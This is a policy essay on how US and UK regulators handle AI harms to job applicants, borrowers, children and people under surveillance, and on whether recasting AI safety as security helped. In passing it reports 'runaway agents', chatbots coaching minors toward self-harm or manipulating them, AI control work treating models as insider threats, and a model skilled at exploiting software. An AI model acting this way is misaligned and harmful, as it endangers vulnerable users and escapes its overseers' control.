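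In Britain the same woman has stronger protection on paper. The Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, and ministers have not told regulators to stop enforcing it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can investigate employers, support claimants and go to court. It backed Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier who said he lost his work because facial-recognition checks discriminated against him as a Black man, and the company settled in 2024. But the commission's budget, which has to cover every kind of discrimination in England, Scotland and Wales, is roughly £17 million a year, about a quarter of AISI's.

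The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, has done the most relevant British work on hiring tools. In November 2024 it published the results of its audits of companies that make them. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. Unlike individual complaints, an audit like this helps people who never suspect that software has treated them unfairly. Parliament loosened the limits on fully automated decisions in 2025, but kept people's right to contest such decisions and ask for human review.

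### A borrower refused credit

Suppose a lender's model refuses a car loan to a Black woman who has always paid her debts on time, because people who shop where she does default slightly more often. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give her specific reasons for the refusal. Those reasons might help her find a mistake in her file, but she won't learn from them that the model turns down Black applicants with good records more often than white ones.

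Until recently, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could have looked for that pattern by examining the lender. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, the bureau said it no longer used disparate impact when supervising lenders or enforcing the law, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It now looks for direct evidence that a lender meant to discriminate, which will rarely exist when the lender uses a model trained on repayment data.

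The bureau wrote this approach into its rules in April 2026. It received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing, argues that it makes lenders more likely to use discriminatory policies and algorithms. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for the industry's lawyers, the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the blog suggests the case could reach a Supreme Court likely to side with the bureau.

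The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is now less able to help the borrower. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026 by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the bureau lost almost 40% of its staff between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau also closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, it has started one enforcement case, down from between 8 and 56 a year. Its plan to cut the workforce by 67% is still being fought in court, and a judge has put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

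The bureau's explanation resembles the defenders' reply, because the bureau says it will do less wherever states have and use ample authority of their own. GAO found that the bureau hasn't identified which lenders it means, has stopped taking part in examinations with groups of states and has withdrawn from joint enforcement efforts. A body that passes work to another would normally hand over its cases and tell the new body what to watch, but here the states must guess what to watch.

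Some states are trying to deal with these harms. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Home buyers also have more legal protection than car buyers, since disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. But the April 2025 order covers all federal agencies, so home buyers too will probably depend on private lawsuits and states.

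Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine a lender any amount it considers appropriate. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and borrowers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The Equality Act also applies to lending. But the FCA has chosen to rely on these general rules and has no specific ones for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this "wait-and-see" approach for exposing consumers to potentially serious harm. The FCA is well equipped but has done little publicly about biased credit models, which is a milder problem than a regulator giving up looking for them.

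### A child and a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots are AI systems that play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. After months of nightly conversations, one might begin encouraging a lonely 14-year-old to hurt himself. American officials have been far more active on this harm than on the other two.

The federal regulator is the FTC. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. A year later it confirmed a broader investigation, opened that summer, of AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). By mid-October the agency, whose chairman sits on the new AI task force, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety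 failures* (2026).

The subpoenas may have more to do with the summer's runaway agents than with children, though the reports that Bot Mutiny summarised didn't identify the conduct under investigation. If runaway agents are the focus, a civilian consumer agency will be investigating misalignment, contrary to the idea that such work needs a security body. The FTC's lawyers would also have less time for chatbots that harm teenagers, so work on misalignment could crowd out work on consumer harm even at a consumer regulator.

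State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have done most of the work on child protection. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm, and that Texas filed its own suit nine days later. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI offering ChatGPT to minors and to stop it developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The Florida request goes well beyond child protection and, if granted, would give a state court some say over how a frontier developer works.

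Families can also act without waiting for officials. California's law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue, and companion companies settled five wrongful-death cases within 14 months, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. New York and Connecticut also have companion chatbot laws.

Lawsuits come after the harm, and sometimes after the company has run out of money. Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and in October 2026 a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and other consumers in any sale of the business or its assets, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They raised concerns about the company's safety and its privacy practices. A companion company's records may include its users' most intimate conversations, which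 a buyer might want.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament wrote the act mainly for social media and search engines, but Ofcom explained in November 2024 that it also covers chatbots that search the web or that users build and share with one another. Children who talked privately to other chatbots had much less protection. In February 2026 ministers promised to close this gap by extending the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Much of what harms lonely children would still fall outside those duties because it is legal, such as a chatbot begging a child not to log off.

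Two other British regulators could act. The ICO investigated Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, in 2023 over its risks to children's privacy, and closed the case the following year after the company carried out a proper risk assessment. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to rule that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court. A chatbot that manipulates people into paying for longer conversations seems a natural target for the CMA.

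These regulators received little money specifically for AI. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help all of Britain's regulators build their AI skills, less than a sixth of AISI's annual funding.

### Washington against the states

With federal agencies withdrawing, state law matters more, but it varies a lot:

| State | Main law on AI decisions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
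| Illinois | Bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| California | Applies discrimination law to automated hiring tools, with separate privacy rules on automated decisions | Hiring rules in force since October 2025, privacy rules start 1 January 2027 |
| Texas | Bans AI built or used with intent to discriminate | In force since January 2026 |
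| Colorado | Duties on companies that use AI in important decisions | Starts 1 January 2027, after a repeal and a lawsuit |

The woman whose CV the software rejected could therefore ask a state agency for help in Chicago, but a gap in pass rates alone wouldn't prove a breach of the Texas law. Texas officials are willing to sue AI companies, as their case against OpenAI shows. They protect children vigorously and reject disparate impact as a basis for liability, as the federal government does.

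Colorado passed the country's most ambitious law against AI discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and in May the state replaced the act with a narrower one (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*; Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the suit. The state's attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*) objected that the promise isn't binding and asked for a year's delay after the final rules come out. Both suggest that little will change at first for borrowers and job applicants when the new act takes effect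 on 1 January. California's privacy rules start on the same day but apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The federal government has also been trying to block state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge them. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of the problem. It also told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. That exception doesn't formally protect child-safety laws from the task force, but it fits how officials have treated the three people in these examples.

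The order also required the FTC, the country's main consumer regulator, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they steer their models' outputs to satisfy states such as Colorado, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A hiring company might then worry about federal enforcement if it adjusted its software to close the gap between men and women, and about state enforcement if it didn't. That would make it riskier to fix one of the harms that critics say nobody is handling.

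This order is the best evidence that security concerns have damaged work on domestic harms. It opens by linking American leadership in AI to national and economic security, then argues that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries. Securitization theory would predict this use of a foreign rival to justify dropping an ordinary domestic protection. But the order also complains about ideological bias and the cost of following 50 different sets of rules, and opponents of regulation were making both complaints before anyone cited China. The security argument may have strengthened a case that the administration would have made anyway.

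### Civil liberties

The fourth person is someone whose messages an intelligence agency has collected and searched with AI. She probably doesn't know this, and the regulators above can't do much for her, because the agency is part of the government.

After the attacks of 2001, the United States created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review federal counter-terrorism programmes. The board has five seats and access to classified material. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of the quorum it needs for official decisions. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security laid off almost all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints from the public. The department said that offices like it had obstructed immigration enforcement. Congress had created the office by law, and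 after civil-rights groups sued, the department said it would keep performing the functions the law requires.

Even at full strength, neither body would have covered everything. The board could ask how the NSA uses AI to search for terrorists, but testing a commercial model's hacking skills is probably outside its remit. Hickok criticised the June 2026 order on frontier models for not addressing privacy or how well the models can profile people. The order also gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and outsiders can't use freedom-of-information requests to learn the NSA's criteria or results.

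Someone outside the intelligence agencies also has to check that they obey the ban on unlawful AI surveillance in Trump's June memorandum. The court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance and the intelligence committees in Congress can still do this, but both work mainly in secret. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it was Anthropic, a supplier, that publicly pressed the government about mass surveillance.

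Britain has kept its equivalent oversight bodies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and, normally, a senior judge working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants. The commissioner's office inspects the intelligence agencies, and a separate tribunal hears complaints from people who think the agencies have spied on them unlawfully. The ICO and the EHRC have overlapping roles in overseeing police use of AI. In August 2025 the EHRC called the London police force's policy on live facial recognition unlawful and won permission to intervene in a court case about it. But these arrangements were designed to oversee surveillance, and none of the bodies has a clear duty to examine what MI5's new AI centre does with data that companies share with it.

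### Would the safety institutes have helped?

| Who was harmed | American overseer | British overseer | Did the safety institutes cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Working in some states, mostly on paper federally | Working but small | Britain's promised general bias tests, then dropped them |
| Borrower | Mostly on paper, with a few active states | Strong powers, little visible AI enforcement | No published work on lending in either country |
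| Child | Working, mainly through state lawsuits | Working for some chatbots, with a gap for private ones | Britain's studies emotional dependence, though not individual products |
| Person under surveillance | Badly weakened in 2025 | Working for surveillance warrants | No |

Neither institute ever had the power to compensate anyone, fine a lender or order an employer to change its software. All four people would still have needed a regulator or a court if both institutes had kept their 2023 names and remits.

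An institute with access to models could still help in a way that regulators can't. Suppose 500 employers use hiring software that 20 companies have built on the same frontier model, and the model slightly marks down CVs with gaps for childcare. Each employer rejects only a few women because of it. The EHRC or the EEOC would have to investigate firm by firm, and might find the evidence too thin each time. A tester who gave the underlying model 10,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for the gap, could find the fault in an afternoon, perhaps before the model went on sale. AISI could run that test if ministers hadn't ruled out a focus on bias.

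In the United States, the timing rules out security-led oversight as the main cause of the neglect. The order against disparate-impact enforcement came more than a year before security officials took charge of frontier models in June 2026, and the CFPB began shrinking at about the same time as the order. Competition for funding can't explain it either, because the CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, not from the appropriations that fund the NSA. The administration weakened consumer and anti-discrimination enforcement because it disagreed with what the agencies did. Putting a civilian regulator in charge of frontier AI would not help job applicants or borrowers.

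Because those agencies are weak, a narrow security mission does have greater drawbacks. It makes sense for an intelligence agency to concentrate on hackers when another regulator protects borrowers, and Britain can still claim with some justification that one does. But the EEOC and the CFPB, the agencies that officials in Washington point to, have publicly stopped looking for the kind of discrimination AI systems are most likely to cause.

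## Did the security label protect frontier safety work?

The shift to security language may have helped people who study dangerous capabilities and runaway models, though it did nothing for job applicants or borrowers. In early 2025, when governments had turned against the phrase "AI safety", some supporters of this work thought that calling it security would preserve its budgets, staff and access to companies.

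### The Paris summit

Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 mainly to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. France, the next host, renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment. Researchers who wanted to present work on new security threats had to do so in hotels around Paris. According to Axios (2025), staff of the US AI Safety Institute were not invited to the summit.

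On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he thought excessive regulation could kill a new industry, and he suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He also accused governments, businesses and nonprofits of using AI to push social agendas, and mentioned image generators that had shown George Washington as black. But he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and said safety concerns didn't all "go out the window".

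Vance's speech left room for work on hackers and hostile states but very little for work on bias. Research on models that misbehave on their own fell somewhere in between. Calling that research security work might make it sound less like a social agenda, but would hardly satisfy Vance if the research still led to rules for companies.

Britain renamed its institute three days later. Meyer saw this as part of a strategy to fall into line with Trump, and Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described it similarly. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's closing statement, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security.

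### The tactic's advocates and critics

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh openly defended a narrower focus in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He argued that work on the most advanced models threatened Vance's agenda less than broad regulation did, and that American support "should be more easily achieved with a narrower focus". His version of security included loss of control, and he quoted Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

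American advocacy groups adapted their arguments too. In Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025), Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund presented chip export controls and domestic chip production as ways to make AI safer, and called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute mentioned both a "strategic advantage over China" and preventing catastrophic risks. The think tank Brookings urged the administration to keep the American institute so it could assess realistic risks to national security and public safety.

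Some researchers made the case directly to security specialists. *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* describes an event alongside the summit where Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, gave a talk titled "AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care". He presented advanced AI as a possible insider threat.

If the security label was a tactic to protect safety work, officials could hardly admit it. Ian Hogarth may have believed that the British institute's focus had always been security, or he may have said so to protect his staff.

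People had also used the phrase "AI safety" tactically. A Tech Policy Press article that welcomed the phrase's decline called it a "malleable term" that people had used to discuss hacking and disinformation while placating those who feared human extinction.

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht described a growing consensus among safety advocates that they should be "learning to speak Republican", but he doubted that the new vocabulary would work. He expected policymakers to notice that the new head of AI security looked a lot like the old head of AI safety, and to ask what had changed. He thought renaming was futile unless advocates gave up some of their demands. Adding secure data centres and tough export controls to their old list of demands hadn't removed its political baggage.

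### Would the institutes have survived anyway?

Both institutes still exist, but they might have survived under their old names. The claim that the security label protected their work is testable only if it means that, if the two governments had kept the word "safety" and the old remits, at least one institute would have lost money, staff or company access that it kept. The American evidence is mostly against this claim.

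| If security language saved the American institute | What happened |
|---|---|
| The danger should have passed only after the change | It escaped the worst of the 2025 cuts before its renaming |
| Officials should have refused to keep "safety" | They considered a name that included it |
| A name without "security" should have given little protection | Neither of its names since June 2025 has included the word |
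| Companies should have opened up because of the change | OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in 2024 |

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported an earlier plan that kept "safety" in the institute's name. It said the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts and that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The final version, in June 2025, was less favorable to safety, but the earlier draft suggests the administration would not have shut down an institute just for having "safety" in its name.

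Some supporters of the institute thought the word "safety" was a liability. In late 2024, before Vance's speech, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. The proposed name mentioned neither safety nor security. The international network of AI safety institutes later made a similar choice and now has "measurement, evaluation and science" in its title, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Dropping "safety" may have mattered more than adopting "security", which wasn't always welcome either. Lutnick had complained about regulation in the name of national security.

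A better version of the claim is that the security argument, rather than the label, protected the institute. Jason Green-Lowe and others objected to the planned layoffs on security grounds. One former Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word safety would eventually be dangerous, and that the cuts made no sense for an administration trying to maintain national dominance. Such warnings may have persuaded someone, but the institute also had support from industry and both parties. The reprieve might also have been luck, since the cost-cutters fired and rehired people haphazardly elsewhere.

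Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the June renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement reported in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He thought the remaining challenge was to give the center enough resources and authority. His group had a reason to sound pleased, because it wanted Congress to support the center. Carvão, writing the next month, was more critical. He thought the new name "codifies governing intent", which he took to be speed and light regulation. Carson was right to worry about resources, since the security mission didn't bring the center much money.

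It is hard to find a threat that the institute in Britain needed protection from. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* treated the government's continued investment in the institute as a sign that Britain might defend what it had started at Bletchley. ITIF (2025), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, said the renaming "achieves little" because the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks. It also thought the change drew attention to the institute's limited relevance. That view of its relevance now looks wrong, since by July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was calling the institute the anchor of Britain's leadership on AI governance.

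The new name may have won goodwill in Washington, which is useful to a British body that tests American models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not publicly made their cooperation conditional on the institute's name. Ministers could probably have kept the old name and most of the budget.

### What brought testing back

In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described the American institute as "effectively done for". Fifteen months later it was adding new companies to its testing programme. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who worries about AI risk, had predicted something like this in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. He pointed out that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022 and expected it to be quite different again in 2026.

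Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to a new model, Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at exploiting software flaws convinced officials that it endangered national security. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. An official who learned that a model could break into important networks would have wanted to test it regardless of the testing body's name.

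Security language may still have helped by keeping the center running until the White House suddenly took an interest. Axios had expected the center to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but reported in May 2026 that it had kept testing. The center therefore still had staff, methods and contacts. If the government had dispersed the team in 2025, rebuilding it would have taken months. The NSA could presumably have tested models' hacking abilities without the center, and the June order soon put the NSA in charge of that testing. Tests for chemical and biological risks would have been harder to replace.

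Testing also resumed with little of the earlier focus on safety. At the end of May, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which had launched with about 200 industry partners. The group would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National (2026), though its six task groups would still work on measurement and evaluation. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that safety wasn't the centrepiece of the June order.

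By then "security" had become a popular label in Congress. The June bill to write the center into law would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and the House science committee approved it unanimously, Roll Call reported. Obernolte, who had wanted "advancement and reliability" in 2024, sponsored this bill too. The vote is good evidence that security can unite the two parties, but it came after Mythos, so it is weak evidence about 2025.

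### What the label cost

Some topics don't fit under a security heading. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy did not object to the new name of Britain's AISI but worried about a scope limited to harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. An AI system running a water supply, for example, might fail without any perpetrator. The best reply is that people inside a security body can often find a way to fit such work in. Shlegeris's comparison of deceptive models to untrustworthy employees presents them as a security problem, and AISI's alignment research grew after the renaming. But this depends on having researchers who want to make that argument, and no comparable argument is available for a hiring tool that marks women down.

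Secrecy is another drawback. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. Since June, outsiders have seen little of what the American center finds in leading models. Defenders can reply that a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a nerve agent would help people who want to make one, but that doesn't justify secrecy about whether a model lies to its users. Some work is still published. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of AI risks in chemistry and the first benchmark from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

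Safety advocates also came to depend on politicians who worry more about China than about losing control of AI. A comment under Leicht's essay cites a history of the scientists who campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s. They had to uphold nuclear deterrence to have any influence, and then equally qualified scientists disputed whether a test ban would work. An AI safety group that has argued for beating China will find it similarly awkward to ask for a slowdown. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, adds that predicting a security takeover can help bring it about. He points out that Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build computing power for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms, although a security pitch would have been easy.

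The reply is that political allies can broaden their interests. The October letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the intelligence chief for what the Senate Commerce Committee called a "comprehensive approach to AI safety" as well as cyber threats. Their main reason for testing was still national security, so this progress is limited. In 2025, having allies with narrow interests was also better than having none.

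The loss of trust among groups working on bias is harder to measure. Most of the evidence consists of reactions from the first few weeks, such as Michael Birtwistle's objections to the British renaming. Some of the damage also had other causes. The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, stepped back from policy advocacy that same month, citing the wider retreat from regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh responds to critics like Birtwistle that the two agendas need separate processes, because combining them would increase tensions and water down the results. That is reasonable advice for a summit, where governments have to agree on one text, but a research institute can give the subjects to different teams, as AISI already does with manipulation and cyber-attacks.

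### Separate verdicts

In Britain, the security label did little harm to alignment research and possibly some good. The government wanted to please Washington, and the label let it keep paying for work on runaway AI without using the word "safety", which Washington disliked. The institute's money and existing researchers explain more of the growth than the label does. Leicht's warning that renaming would fail without a change of agenda was too pessimistic for Britain, though the government did give up work on bias, which was probably the part Washington liked least. In the United States, the label may have helped keep a few specialists employed, but the center has published too little on how models behave to show that the label protected a research programme.

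The claim is strongest for testing. Security arguments probably helped the American center last until Mythos appeared, and they made it easy for the administration to reverse itself without admitting that its predecessor had been right. Mythos's hacking ability mattered more than the security label, though. The label also meant that outsiders learned less from the tests and that the NSA got the main decision.

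The security label did not protect work on domestic harms. In the United States, that work would have suffered anyway, because the administration was already dismantling the relevant enforcement. In Britain, ministers dropped the institute's promised work on bias as part of the new security mission, although the institute doesn't seem to have been in danger of closing.

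## Did counter-terrorism after 2001 crowd out preparation for pandemics and natural disasters?

The British and American AI institutes have had security missions for less than two years, too short a time to show what happens to the subjects their governments care less about. American emergency planning after 2001 has a much longer record. That September, hijackers killed almost 3,000 people, and soon afterwards letters containing anthrax spores killed five more. Congress and President George W. Bush then spent billions of dollars on defence against terrorism, including biodefence, which means preparing for the deliberate release of germs.

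The case is useful because the same hospitals, laboratories and emergency crews deal with deliberate and natural threats. A nurse who spends the morning vaccinating ambulance drivers against smallpox can't spend it immunising children, so crowding out should appear in records of hours, grants and doses. *Homeland Security* (2005), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined 36 abilities that the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted emergency services to have, and found that 30 were useful for attacks, accidents and natural disasters alike.

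This much overlap in the work also supports the opposite argument, that counter-terrorism money helps with floods and influenza too. The main exception was prevention, where all the abilities on the list concerned terrorists, because people can stop an attack but not a hurricane. Testing an AI model before release is a form of prevention, so security money may help less with other AI risks than it did with other hazards in emergency planning.

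### Grants for anthrax and for other microbes

NIAID, the infectious-disease institute within the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), spent $42 million on biodefence in 2001 and about $1.66 billion in 2005. In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists protested in the journal *Science* with *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, NIH's director (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005). The letter gave counts of the grants that mentioned different kinds of microbe.

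| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes on the government's bioweapons list | 33 | 497 | About 15 times as many |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | Down 27% |
| Model microbes, which scientists use to study basic biology | 490 | 289 | Down 41% |

The signatories concluded that NIH was moving money from common diseases to rare ones. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists made similar criticisms soon afterwards, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

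According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, replied that the $1.5 billion a year was new money that other departments would otherwise have spent. In its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID added that its budget for everything except biodefence had grown by 52% between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH. It also objected to the microbiologists' count, which covered only four of the panels that review such grants, when 30 were doing so by 2004, and compared a period of five years with one of four years and four months.

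That last objection is fair, but the missing eight months explain only part of the falls. If grants had continued at the same rate for those months, the falls would still have been about 16% for other disease-causing microbes and 32% for model microbes. The choice of panels matters more. When NIAID counted grants from all panels, those for bacterial physiology rose sharply from 2003. But the biodefence money arrived then, and the total probably includes work on anthrax and similar germs, so it doesn't show whether basic research on harmless bacteria shrank.

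Within NIAID's main type of research grant, biodefence grants rose from 95 in 2001 to an estimated 887 in 2005. Other grants rose from 3,242 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to about 3,280, which NIAID blamed on inflation and a flat budget. Some of the biodefence growth came from relabelling research on plague and anthrax, which ordinary microbiology budgets had paid for before 2003. Moving those projects freed money for research on other germs.

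The institute also defined biodefence broadly. The new money supported work on tuberculosis, influenza, food poisoning and the SARS coronavirus, all of which spread naturally. Research on salmonella more than tripled between 2000 and 2004.

In 2004 NIAID funded 25.9% of biodefence applications and 23.5% of the rest, so scientists had little reason to switch fields just to improve their odds. But the odds would also be similar if many scientists had already moved towards the new money, so they don't rule out the loss of talent that the microbiologists feared. Overall, NIAID was right that biodefence hadn't taken money from its other research, though the microbiologists may still have been right about their own part of that research.

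### The smallpox campaign

President Bush announced in December 2002 that the government would offer smallpox vaccine to health and emergency workers. Nobody had caught the disease naturally since 1977, but war with Iraq was approaching and officials feared that an enemy might have the virus. Bush said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, planned to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteers against smallpox in 30 days, followed by up to 10 million more. By the tenth week it had vaccinated about 6% of the first 500,000, according to GAO (2003). The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) puts the eventual total at just under 40,000. In August 2004 the programme vaccinated five people. The armed forces, which could order people to be vaccinated, had vaccinated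 more than 500,000 by October 2003, according to *Smallpox Vaccination*, a review of the military programme.

Some volunteers dropped out after reports of heart inflammation and three fatal heart attacks, although later research found no evidence that the vaccine had raised the risk of heart attacks. Others never saw why they should take part. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* blames officials for not explaining why they had chosen smallpox or why the matter was urgent, and suggests that secrecy may have constrained the CDC. Hospital managers wondered whether the government was withholding information.

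The target had a weak basis. The CDC's vaccine advisers first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. They later accepted 500,000 after what their chairman called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation of about 100 staff at each of the country's roughly 5,100 acute-care hospitals.

The smallpox campaign took up local health departments' staff time. Some delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics or cut work on smoking and maternal health. One county was fighting a tuberculosis outbreak with staff already stretched by budget cuts and smallpox work. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local agencies said that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. The agencies had a motive to say so because they wanted more money, but many had set aside broader plans they had already drawn up.

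A security programme that concentrates on one weapon can therefore crowd out other security work. The tests under the June 2026 order cover only hacking, so they could have a similar effect.

### Anthrax vaccine and face masks

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, setting aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs that had no ordinary market. The health department could buy a product only if the homeland security secretary had first judged the germ or weapon it countered to be a material threat to the country. The first threats to qualify included anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2026 order gives the NSA's director a similar gatekeeping role.

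BioShield's first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine. The government cancelled it in December 2006 after delays, before VaxGen delivered any doses. Meanwhile, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, kept buying an older anthrax vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, these purchases had used nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million.

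During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials handed out about 85 million N95 masks from the stockpile and never replaced most of them. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the stockpile had only about 12 million. Replacing the masks at roughly a dollar each would have cost about a third of one year's spending on anthrax vaccine.

This looks like a clear case of crowding out, but the security mission was only one cause. Congress had bought the masks with one-off money for pandemic influenza, and it cut the stockpile's budget after 2011. Emergent, which had one main customer, lobbied hard for its vaccine. Officials could also expect hospitals to buy their own masks, but nobody else was going to stock anthrax vaccine.

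Health officials estimated in March 2020 that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year. At that rate, the 85 million missing masks would have lasted about nine days. They could still have protected many nurses in the first weeks, when new supplies were hardest to find.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the national response to disasters, had long followed an all-hazards approach, using the same capabilities to prepare for any kind of emergency, and its plans already included terrorism before 2001. FEMA became part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in March 2003. Knapp (2020) argues in *Managing an Administrative Emergency* that this arrangement often places national security above natural disasters.

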